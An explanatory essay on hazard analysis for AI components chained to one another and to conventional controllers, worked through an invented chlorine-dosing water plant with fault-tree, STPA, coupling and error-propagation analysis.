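# Hazard analysis of AI components that depend on one another and on conventional control systems

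## Components, failures and hazards: the background and an example

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that works out in advance how a system could cause harm, so that its designers can remove the danger or guard against it. Engineers developed most of its methods in the twentieth century for missiles, aircraft and chemical plants, whose parts followed written rules. Many newer systems also contain AI components that learned their behaviour from data. An AI component may pass its output to another AI component or to a conventional controller that runs a pump or a brake. These two kinds of connection fail in different ways, and a method that finds the hazards of one may miss those of the other.

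### Learned components and chains

A learned component, such as an image classifier, a forecaster or a language model, is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. A conventional part has a written functional specification, whereas a learned part's specification is a set of training examples, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs not in the examples, engineers have to assume that similar inputs will produce similar outputs, but sometimes the component has learned the wrong similarity. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to use snow in the background as evidence for bears.

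Accuracy also drops when the inputs after deployment differ from the training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital for military veterans, where conditions that were rare in the training data are common. The same problem occurs in industrial plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners in six other countries, lists "model drift" among the risks and notes that a change to the production process can be enough to affect a model's performance.

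Learned components form a chain when the output of one is the input of the next. A chain may branch or loop. The National Academies describe a typical self-driving car, in which eight vision components feed modules that combine their data and map the surroundings. Planning modules then choose a path, and a control module, which may be learned or conventional, follows it.

### Conventional control systems

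A conventional control system uses sensors, programmed controllers and actuators to hold a physical process within limits by specified rules. Its basic unit is the feedback loop, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, breaks into parts that act in turn:

1. A sensor measures some physical property, such as the concentration of chlorine in water, and sends the value to the controller.
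2. The controller compares the value with a setpoint, the value that the process ought to have, and calculates a correction.
3. An actuator (a valve, a motor, a switch) carries out the controller's command.
4. The process responds, the sensor measures the new value, and the round begins again.

This is a closed loop, because the result of each action affects the next measurement. In an open loop, the controller follows fixed settings and gets no feedback. Loops can also be nested, with one supplying the setpoint of another. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The usual controller in a plant is a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. Critical processes may also have a separate safety system. Its simplest form is a trip, a device that shuts equipment off when a measurement passes a limit.

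### The example: a water works

The water works in this example and all its figures are invented. A dosing pump adds chlorine to the drinking water, and the controller and the trip both use the chlorine concentration at the plant's outlet, in milligrams per litre (mg/L).

| Part | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | learned (forecaster) | reads the plant's sensors and forecasts demand for water |
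| Model B | learned (language model) | writes a chlorine dosing plan from the forecast, including a setpoint |
| Model C | learned (language model) | reviews the plan and approves or rejects it |
| Programmable controller | conventional | accepts an approved setpoint between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L and adjusts the dosing pump to hold it |
| Trip | conventional | stops the dosing pump when chlorine at the outlet passes 3.5 mg/L |

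Models A, B and C form a chain. The link from C to the controller differs from the links between models because it lets a number from a language model set the target of a physical control loop. The loss to prevent is overdosed water (above 4 mg/L) leaving the plant.

The example partly matches typical uses of AI in plants. CISA sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a layered map of a plant that runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, which fits model A. Language models typically work in the business layers, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Models B and C go further, because their output returns to a controller at level 1.

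### Fault, failure, hazard and loss

Dependability engineers mostly follow the definitions of failure, error and fault in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, though many errors do not. A fault is the cause of an error. Suppose that model A's software doubles a flow reading whenever a sensor restarts. The bug is a fault, and it may lie dormant for a year. After a restart, the doubled reading in memory is an error. If model A then sends model B a wrong forecast, model A has failed.

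Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on the level of the system the analyst is looking at. Model A's failure is a fault in the plant as a whole, and the plant may tolerate it. Both terms describe departures from what a part or system should do. Many such departures harm nobody, so the terms alone cannot describe danger.

Hazards and losses are defined for the whole system. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on the method that Leveson developed, define a loss as losing something that the people concerned value and are not willing to lose, such as life, property, a mission or a reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions outside the system. In their example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anybody dies also depends on the wind and the location of the nearest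 city, which the plant's engineers do not control. Under this definition, brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, such as a vehicle coming too close to an obstacle, rather than a hazard itself.

For the water works, the hazard is that the water between the dosing point and the outlet contains more than 4 mg/L of chlorine. The worst-case condition is that customers keep drawing water. An analyst could define the loss as a later event, as the nuclear example does, and count only illness among customers. The fictional operator instead defines it as overdosed water leaving the outlet, because it considers any such release unacceptable.

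A system can reach a hazard even when every part meets its specification. Leveson and Thomas collect such accidents. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that software could shut the descent engines off at once. Unfolding the legs produced false touchdown signals. Engineers could have expected these, but the software's requirements did not cover them, and the software shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not close. An interlock designed to prevent reverse thrust in flight therefore kept the thrust reversers from deploying. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment.

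The water works can do the same. Suppose that the pipe from the dosing point to the outlet holds 30 cubic metres and that the incoming water contains no chlorine. Model A correctly forecasts low demand overnight. Water will therefore stand longer in the town's mains, so model B raises the setpoint from its usual 1.0 to 2.0 mg/L, the top of the permitted range, and model C approves. At the evening flow of 100 litres a second, the pump has to add 200 milligrams of chlorine a second. When demand falls as forecast, the flow drops to 40 litres a second. The outlet reading has not changed yet, so the pump goes on adding 200 milligrams a second, and the newly dosed water contains 200 ÷ 40 = 5 mg/L. That water takes 30,000 ÷ 40 = 750 seconds, or twelve and a half minutes, to reach the outlet. The trip stops the pump only when it arrives, and by then the whole pipe is full of overdosed water on its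 way to the town.

The forecast was right, the setpoint was within the range, the controller kept the reading it had at the setpoint, and the trip acted at its limit, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Either pacing the pump to the measured flow or placing a trip sensor close to the dosing point would have helped. At the usual setpoint, the same fall in demand would have produced only 2.5 mg/L, so the hazard would not have shown up in years of safe operation.

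Whether "nothing failed" is true depends on how failure is defined. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that describes its function inadequately, and by that definition the lander's software did fail. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because an analyst who lists only the ways in which parts can depart from their specifications will miss the quiet night at the water works. The standard for failure is even looser for learned components. If the specification is a set of examples, a bad forecast on a day unlike any of them breaks no written rule. In the water works example, a wrong output counts as a failure of the model that produced it, whatever the training data contained.

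Hazard analysis of a plant with learned components has to cover both component failures and system failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish the two, defining system failures as those that come from unanticipated interactions among parts that work correctly. They attribute disasters including Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the crashes involving the Boeing 737's MCAS software to system failure, alone or combined with a failed component. But they devoted most of their report to component failure, because they judged the AI systems of the time unreliable enough to be a significant source of it.

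### Two ways of counting

A component fails on demand when it responds wrongly or not at all to a call, and the probability of this failure is per call, not per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby use this measure in their example of a rare failure, "no more than once in a million demands". If the water works' trip fails on one call in 100 and gets four calls a year, it will fail about once in 25 years.

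A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. If 10 of model B's 1,000 plans are wrong and model C approves 2 of those 10, the probability of approval given a wrong plan is 0.2, and the probability that a plan is both wrong and approved is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) includes a standard conditional probability called beta, which is the probability of a consequence of a given severity once a part has failed in a particular way.

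### Where the methods come from

**Fault trees and failure mode tables.** A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and traces it back, through logical gates, to the combinations of basic events that could cause it. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written in the early 1960s for the Minuteman nuclear missile, credits the idea to a Bell Telephone Laboratories study of September 1962, and Ericson (1999) names H. Watson and A. Mearns as its inventors. Boeing wanted to calculate the probability of an inadvertent or faulty launch and find the failures that contributed too much to it. It specified that failures occur at random and that the analysis starts from the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated. Boeing later adapted the technique to aircraft. A failure mode table starts from the parts. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it can fail, then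 the effect on the part itself, the next assembly and the whole system. The Reliability Analysis Center says that NASA originated the version that also ranks failures by how serious and how likely they are. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) dates failure mode tables to 1949 and notes that authors disagree about the year and the organisation that originated them.

**Systems-theoretic analysis.** Leveson and Thomas trace systems-theoretic analysis to the systems theory that engineers and biologists developed after the Second World War, whose first engineering uses were in missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. It starts from the objection that studying a system's parts separately and adding up the results works only if the parts behave the same alone as together and no feedback or other indirect interaction connects them. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, therefore treats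 safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen because nothing enforced a necessary constraint on the system's behaviour. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, and it looks for commands that are unsafe in their context.

**Dependency analysis**, the third family, grew out of concern about power grids, telephone networks and other infrastructure. According to the handbook chapter *System and Sector Interdependencies*, the US government commission report *Critical Foundations* warned in the 1990s that links between such systems could go unrecognised until a major failure. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly set out a framework in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001), citing the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite and the long power crisis in California. In passages reprinted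 by Penn State World Campus, they distinguish physical, cyber, geographic and logical links. A power line and an optical fibre under the same bridge have a geographic link because damage to the bridge can cut both, even though neither affects the other. For AI components, the same kind of analysis covers anything that several of them depend on, such as a common model, sensor or power supply.

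## How a link between two AI components differs from a link to a controller

Two components are coupled when the behaviour of one affects the other. An analyst describes the coupling by stating what passes between them and how quickly it takes effect. A chain link carries the output of one learned component to another, as when model B receives model A's forecast. A control link carries a measurement, a setpoint or a command into or out of a conventional control system, as when the controller adjusts the dosing pump. The link from model C to the controller combines the two.

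### Six properties compared

| Property | Chain link at the water works | Control link at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| How exactly the interface is specified | Model A writes that demand will be "low", and nothing defines "low" | The setpoint is a number in mg/L between 0.5 and 2.0 |
| How a failure shows | A wrong forecast looks like any other forecast | A sensor with a broken wire sends a signal outside its normal range, which sets off an alarm |
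| Timing | A plan may take one minute or ten | The pump needs a new command every second |
| Reversibility | Model B can replace a plan that model C rejects | Nobody can call back chlorinated water that has left the outlet |
| Whether the receiver can check what it gets | Model C can compare the plan with the forecast, but may miss a mistake | The controller checks only the range, so 2.0 mg/L passes on any night |
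| Effect of a change to one side | A new version of model A may make model B's plans worse | A new pump with the same data sheet needs no change to the controller |

Most of these tendencies have exceptions. A chain link, for example, can have a much more exact interface than the one in the table. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in free text, without a departure airport or a fare class. The booking agent makes its usual assumption, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, those two fields stay empty and the booking agent stops to ask. A similar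 form at the water works would force model A to give demand in litres a second. It would catch a missing number but not a wrong one.

A chain of AI components typically fails by producing output that is wrong but well-formed. Reid and colleagues call it a cascading reliability failure when the next agent accepts such output as valid and builds on it. Failures in conventional equipment can be just as hard to notice. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts how a Patriot battery failed to intercept the Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in the Gulf War. A timing error in the battery's software had made its tracking less precise the longer it ran. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the reactor's coolant. According to *Book Review*, a review of a book on such accidents, the light on the control panel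 showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The two links differ more in what engineers can do about a silent failure. A sensor on the valve itself would have shown its true position, because "closed" has a definite meaning that an instrument can measure immediately. But the operator cannot measure tonight's demand this afternoon, and learns whether model A was right only after the night is over, when the plan has already been carried out.

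Timing and reversibility usually go together. For long tasks in a chain, Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints so that the operator can return the agents to the last good state. At the water works, this helps only until the controller accepts the setpoint. On the quiet night, no checkpoint could have removed the overdosed water from the pipe. Software actions can also be irreversible. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. An analyst therefore has to ask what an output sets in motion and whether that can be undone, even when the output is digital.

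The controller's check is crude, but it rejects a setpoint of 2.1 mg/L every time. Model C could reject 2.0 mg/L because the night will be quiet, which the controller cannot do, but it could also approve 20 mg/L. In one pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic that Reid and colleagues describe, later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The two checks are worth having together because each can catch errors that the other misses.

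### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, classifies systems along two dimensions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between components, leading to events that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Its opposite is linearity. The paper defines tight coupling as heavy dependence between parts, so that a change in one quickly affects the rest. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from a US health agency, emphasizes that a tightly coupled process, once started, has to finish within a certain period.

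According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, complex systems have feedback loops, shared connections, indirect information and operators with a limited understanding of the process. Tightly coupled systems allow no delay, follow a fixed order of steps, have only one way to reach the goal, and have little slack in supplies or staff. A system can have one property without the other. A dam is linear rather than complex, because people can understand how it fails, but it is tightly coupled, because its failure brings down other parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will sooner or later have accidents that nobody could foresee. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure,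 even if they are rare.

At first glance, chains resemble the university and physical control resembles the dam. There is a fairly good case for calling chains complex, because their operators see only outputs and have a limited understanding of how the models produce them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that more complex AI components with broader roles make a system harder to comprehend, and so bring more normal accidents. Chains also usually have slack, since an operator can run a model again, use another model or wait until morning.

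They can lose that slack, however. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, judged that AI models were not tightly coupled because few systems piped models together, and expected this to change. It has since changed, and Reid and colleagues describe companies whose agents already coordinate work across departments. But connected models are still not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense if the chain can pause. Bianchi and colleagues proposed such a pause for a car that a language model helps to drive, with a screen asking the user to confirm each operation. The water works could ask an operator to confirm each new setpoint. Without that step, an approval from model C goes straight into a process with deadlines, and any mistake in the chain has to be found before the water reaches the outlet.

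The comparison of physical control with a dam is weaker. The dosing loop alone is tightly coupled and close to linear, but Perrow already classed nuclear and chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled when they had only conventional control. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, all within the first thirteen seconds, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Dulac and colleagues add that tight coupling produces complexity because it connects each part to many others. Physical control therefore tends to be tightly coupled, but it does not tend to be linear once a plant has many loops.

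Designers can also loosen tight coupling. Dulac and colleagues point to air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. At the water works, a tank of 144 cubic metres just before the outlet would delay the water by an hour at the night flow of 40 litres a second, long enough to test it. Dulac and colleagues consider Perrow too pessimistic, partly because coupling can be loosened in this way. They argue that he treated redundancy, which adds complexity, as the only engineering remedy, when decoupling and simpler designs can reduce complexity.

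Writers on AI have also used Perrow's label too freely. Bianchi and colleagues say Chernobyl unfolded much as he had outlined, but Perrow's own entry excludes it, along with Bhopal and the Challenger space shuttle, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. *Machine Failing* likewise denies that the Patriot failure was a normal accident, since specialists understood the timing error and had already written a fix. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly states that applying the theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions involved. The word "coupling" also needs care, because *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar, so that bad behaviour spreads faster among them. Similarity is separate from speed and mainly affects whether components fail together.

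### Entanglement

The last row of the table, on changes to one side, shows the least familiar difference. Learned components are entangled when the performance of one depends on the particular behavior and errors of another, so that nobody can safely change either alone. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) lists entanglement among the risks that make such systems expensive to maintain, and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model uses several inputs and the typical values of one shift, retraining may also change the weight the model gives to all the others.

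One of their examples shows how correcting a constant error in one model can make another model's plan worse. Suppose that model A always forecasts 10 per cent too much, and that the operator trained model B on years of those forecasts. When the true demand will be 100 litres a second, model A forecasts 110, and model B has learned to divide by 1.1 and plan for 100. Model A's supplier then corrects the error without telling anyone. Model A now forecasts 100, but model B still divides by 1.1 and plans for 91.

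Sculley and colleagues also describe how such dependence builds up. A team that needs a slightly different prediction may train a small model to correct an existing model's output, and then another to correct the result. Eventually, improving any single model can make the whole system worse, which they call an improvement deadlock.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested this on an image-captioning system with three learned components. A detector listed words for the things in a picture, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a ranking model chose the best one. The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output, fed the corrected output back into the system and had people judge the final captions for 1,000 images.

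Before any correction, 57.8 per cent of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's list of objects raised the share to 69.1 per cent, but correcting its list of activities lowered it to 57.1 per cent. The fall of 0.7 points represents only seven images, which would be weak evidence alone. Individual cases show more clearly how a correction can make a caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the list corrected, the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person, which was less accurate than the original.

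The system could still be improved despite the entanglement. When the researchers corrected all three components, 86.9 per cent of the captions were satisfactory. The value of a correction depended on how well the next component could use it, so testing the detector alone would have been misleading. The designers had expected the detector to be the best place to start, but the ranking model was better.

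*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that retraining the later components after each change does not always keep them from getting worse. It defines a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes one model better by its own test but makes a later model worse, even after the later model has been retrained on the new output.

Their system finds cars and pedestrians using two cameras side by side. The first model estimates disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the left and right images. Distance follows from the formula

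distance = C ÷ disparity,

where C is a constant of the cameras. The formula makes the same error in disparity much more serious for distant objects. Take C = 400, for illustration. A disparity of 40 pixels means 10 metres, and an error of one pixel (39 instead of 40) changes that to 10.3 metres. A disparity of 8 pixels means 50 metres, and an error of one pixel (7 instead of 8) changes that to 57 metres.

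Wu and colleagues trained one version of the model to reduce errors in distance and another to reduce errors in disparity. The second version had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 against 1.28. But when they retrained a car detector on the output of each version, the detector performed worse with the second, with an average precision of 38.75 against 39.91. This is probably because the second version was more accurate on near objects but less accurate on far ones, and most cars were far away.

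Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. The researchers scored that task only on people within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better, yet one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. That detector had been trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier data on distant people apparently made it worse at detecting near ones. When the researchers trained it only on near pedestrians, the new disparity model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. A second detector's score hardly changed on the same measure, so the size of the effect depends on which detector receives the disparity data.

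To explain such results, Wu and colleagues split the later model's avoidable error into three parts:

avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

Upstream error is the error that would remain even with the best possible later model, because the earlier model has lost or distorted something the task needs. Approximation error arises when the later model's type is too simple to use its input fully. Estimation error arises when the later model has too few training examples, or too poor a training method, to learn how to use its input. An update is self-defeating if the earlier model's own score improves while the sum of these three errors grows. Upstream error probably grew for the cars, and either approximation or estimation error probably grew for the pedestrians. If there are two earlier models, their errors may also have cancelled each other out, so that correcting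 one exposes the other.

The components in these older experiments were far weaker than current ones. A modern language model can often read a forecast in plain words without any training on that forecaster, which should reduce approximation and estimation errors. Upstream error is harder to reduce, because model B cannot restore a distinction that model A has dropped. Changes can still combine badly in recent systems. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises itself while in use. In one run it admitted seven changes in a single batch, each safe when tested individually. The balance of its errors flipped, so that it recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes, and ten further rounds of revision did not correct this. These were changes within one system, not updates to separate models in a chain, but the result undermines the same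 assumption that parts which pass their own tests will work together.

Conventional control depends much less on that assumption. Wu and colleagues contrast learned models with traditional software modules, whose explicit specifications let engineers replace one without disturbing the rest. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), of the energy company Equinor, write in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that traditional automation keeps the performance for which engineers qualified it, while a model that goes on learning may not. Replacing a component can still affect a control link. For example, a pump with twice the capacity would deliver twice the chlorine for the same command, but an engineer can work out the effect before installing it because its data sheet states the capacity.

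### Hard cases

Suppose that language model B calls a calculator to work out a dosing rate from a setpoint and a flow. The calculator is a conventional program with an exact interface, and it returns an error message if the expression is invalid. But if model B enters a flow of 1,000 litres a second when the actual flow is 100, at a setpoint of 1.0 mg/L, the calculator returns 1,000 milligrams a second. The arithmetic is correct, but the dosing rate is ten times too high. Nothing in the result distinguishes it from a correct rate. The link is as exact as a control link, but the call has no deadline and can be repeated freely.

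When a vision model is part of a braking system, it estimates the distance to an obstacle in metres and passes that number to a conventional controller, which applies the brakes. A wrong distance looks the same as a correct one, so this link can fail without any sign of error, as a link between two AI components can. It must also meet the deadlines of physical control. At 20 metres a second, a car travels 10 metres during a half-second delay, which leaves no time for a person to confirm the distance on a screen. One partial solution, from the National Academies, is for a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead to slow down as it approaches, which gives the vision system another chance to identify it.

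Adding a conventional guard does not always separate the two components either. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that in many physical systems the guard itself needs learned perception, for instance to detect other vehicles. The National Academies describe the same problem with a detector meant to stop a car from driving itself in fog. If the detector relies on learned vision, it will sometimes miss the fog.

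**An agent that writes a controller's program.** Suppose the water works' operator asks a coding agent for a program that matches the pump's dosing rate to the flow, to fix the quiet-night problem. The agent wrongly includes a minimum dosing rate of 100 milligrams a second. At the usual flow of 100 litres a second and target of 1.0 mg/L, that is exactly the right rate, so the mistake has no effect. If the flow falls to 20 litres a second, the pump still adds 100 milligrams a second and the water contains 5 mg/L. Before anyone loads the program, the connection resembles a chain link, except that engineers can read and test the whole program in advance. After loading, the program is part of a conventional controller and makes the same mistake every time the flow falls, even though no learned component is running.

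### Two kinds or one scale?

The hard cases are evidence against dividing links into two separate kinds, because each case has some properties of both. They are also evidence against a single scale from chain to controller, because the calculator and the braking system would both fall somewhere in the middle even though their dangers are almost opposite.

Two separate questions fit the cases better. The first is whether a written specification or training data determines the sender's output. Training data tends to bring silent errors and entanglement. The second is whether the output starts something that will not wait or that nobody can undo, which tends to bring deadlines and irreversible harm. Both questions have intermediate answers. For example, a form makes a chain link more exact, and a tank gives a control link more time.

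| | Output starts nothing urgent or irreversible | Output starts something urgent or irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Written rules determine the output** | calculator's answer to model B | controller's command to the dosing pump |
| **Training data determines the output** | model A's forecast to model B | vision model's distance to the brake controller |

The setpoint that model C sends to the controller belongs in the same cell as the vision model, even though it is a number within a fixed range. A designer who classified it by its receiver would call it an ordinary control link and might check only the range.

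Most real systems contain both kinds of coupling, so the two questions apply to each link separately rather than to the system as a whole. In the water works, the answers differ from link to link. A more serious limitation is that hazards cross from one link to the next. On the quiet night every component worked as specified, so an analyst who examined each link alone could have passed all of them. The classification helps an analyst decide what to ask at each link, but the analyst still has to follow the effects along the whole path, from the forecast to the water in the pipe.

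## How errors travel through a chain

Every component at the water works did its job on the quiet night. Suppose instead that model A's forecast is wrong and models B and C depend on it. Error propagation occurs when a wrong output passes through later components, which may correct the error, pass it on or enlarge it. The number of wrong plans that reach the controller depends on how often each step makes a mistake and how often a later step corrects one.

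### Ten steps without repair

Suppose that preparing a dosing plan takes ten steps, from cleaning the sensor data to writing down the setpoint. Each step is right 95 per cent of the time, and no step repairs an earlier mistake. The plan is right only if all ten steps are right, so

probability of a right plan = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

About 40 per cent of the plans contain a mistake, although each step looks reliable on its own. To get 99 per cent of plans right, the operator would need each step to be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

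The 95 per cent here is the conditional probability that a step is right when every earlier step was right. Testing each step on correct inputs measures roughly that, but an overall average does not. If an analyst knows only that each step goes wrong on 5 per cent of nights, the share of nights with a right plan could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two steps ever go wrong on the same night, to 95 per cent, if they all go wrong on the same nights.

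### Adding repair

Later steps sometimes put a mistake right. Let e(k) be the share of plans that are wrong after step k, p the probability that a step spoils a right plan, and r the probability that it repairs a wrong one. A plan can be wrong after the next step because it was wrong already and the step did not repair it, or because it was right and the step spoiled it:

e(k+1) = e(k)(1 − r) + (1 − e(k))p.

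The share stops changing when repairs and new mistakes balance, at p ÷ (p + r). With p = 0.05 and r = 0.3, that is about 14 per cent.

| Steps | Wrong plans, no repair | Wrong plans, r = 0.3 | Wrong plans, r = 0.3, if the first input was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.3% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10.4% | 37.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 12.6% | 24.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
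| 20 | 64.2% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Without repair, the share of wrong plans approaches 100 per cent as the chain gets longer. With repair, the share levels off, and after ten steps it hardly depends on whether the first input was right. A chain with repair therefore lowers the share of wrong plans if it starts above that level and raises it if it starts below.

Halving p and doubling r lead to the same balance, 7.7 per cent. In a short chain, however, halving p is better, because only later steps can repair a mistake, and a mistake in the last step goes straight to the controller.

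### Why the repair rate is not constant

The formula treats a plan as either right or wrong and gives every step the same p and r. Real mistakes differ in how easy they are to notice. Suppose half the wrong forecasts are absurd and the other half look plausible. Each later step repairs 60 per cent of the absurd ones that reach it and none of the plausible ones. The first of these steps repairs 30 per cent of all the wrong forecasts, as in the table. But most of those left are plausible, so the second step repairs only 17 per cent of the remainder and the third only 8 per cent. A repair rate measured at one step therefore overstates how many errors a series of similar steps can repair.

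Reviewers may also share the mistake they are meant to catch, or check less carefully because others are checking too. A reviewer that can only approve or reject, such as model C, cannot correct a plan itself. Rejecting a wrong plan keeps it from the controller but leaves the works without a new one.

If the steps differ, their order matters. Suppose 20 per cent of a batch of plans are wrong and two steps review them. Each step makes a correct plan wrong with probability p = 0.05, but the strong step repairs 60 per cent of wrong plans and the weak step repairs 10 per cent. If the strong step comes first, 15.2 per cent of the plans end up wrong, compared with 12.7 per cent if it comes last. The formula for a chain without repair gives the same result in either order because it is a product.

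*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repair rate varied and that the order of the models affected the outcome. The researchers had chains of four language models judge 5,760 invented credit applications. Each model played a role (regulator, data scientist, risk manager or consumer advocate), read the earlier judgements and decided whether to approve, with the last decision binding. The chain was run in all 24 possible orders. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of this effect (14 percentage points for large models in one place, more than 21 in another), so its direction is more certain than its size.

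The small models in these chains corrected about 20 per cent of errors. Models with 70 billion parameters or more corrected fewer than 0.1 per cent and agreed with one another more than 99.9 per cent of the time. With p still at 0.05, the repair formula gives 19 per cent wrong results after ten steps for the small models and 40 per cent for the large ones, the same as for a chain with no repair.

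Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models defer to a confident first judgement. That is plausible, but every chain used a single model for all four roles, so the later agents may have made the same mistake on their own. The larger model can still be the better choice despite its low repair rate. If it spoils only 1 per cent of right results at each step instead of 5, about 10 per cent are wrong after ten steps, compared with 19 per cent for the small model. However, its error rate does not level off as the small model's does, so every additional step adds errors.

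### Measuring each agent's response

Instead of assuming one repair rate, an analyst can plant an error and measure what each agent does with it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, turned this into a model called REPA, short for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents. It works in four stages:

1. Run the workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error such as a changed date.
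2. Have a separate language model, the observer, compare the two runs at the input and output of every agent. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on four channels: factual errors, hallucination (invented content), faithfulness to the sources and relevance to the task.
3. From many such pairs, fit two matrices for each agent. The input-assembly matrix describes how changes in everything the agent reads combine into a change in its input. The response matrix describes how a change in its input becomes a change in its output.
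4. Multiply the matrices in the order in which the agents run, and add the results wherever several paths lead to the same agent.

The matrices are needed because one kind of error can turn into another. Suppose a response matrix has 0.3 in the row for hallucination and the column for factual errors. A factual change of 0.4 in the agent's input then adds 0.12 to the hallucination change in its output.

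With a single channel, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose a planted sensor error at the water works has size 0.8. Model A takes it in fully and has a response of 0.5, so the forecast changes by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Model B weights the forecast by 0.9 and has a response of 0.8, so the plan changes by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.29. If the operator also lets model B read the sensor data directly, with a weight of 0.6, its input changes by 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.84. The plan then changes by 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.67, more than double the change without the direct sensor data.

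Real workflows showed a similar effect. Yu and colleagues planted factual errors in questions that require combining several documents. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the workflows, when every agent that read the shared input received the error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. In one workflow where agents exchanged messages freely, a shared error cut accuracy from 38 to 8 per cent. This is probably because the other agents could outweigh a single misinformed one, but had no correct information to compare with when they all read the same false statement. A repair rate measured with errors in one agent's messages would therefore greatly overstate how often the system would recover from an error in a shared sensor.

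The researchers tested REPA's predictions on three Qwen language models, from 9 to 122 billion parameters, in six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with a fixed number of rounds, and a mesh. They used the predictions to rank the experimental conditions by how strongly a planted error changed the final output, and scored the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression, which fits one matrix from the planted error to the final output and ignores everything in between.

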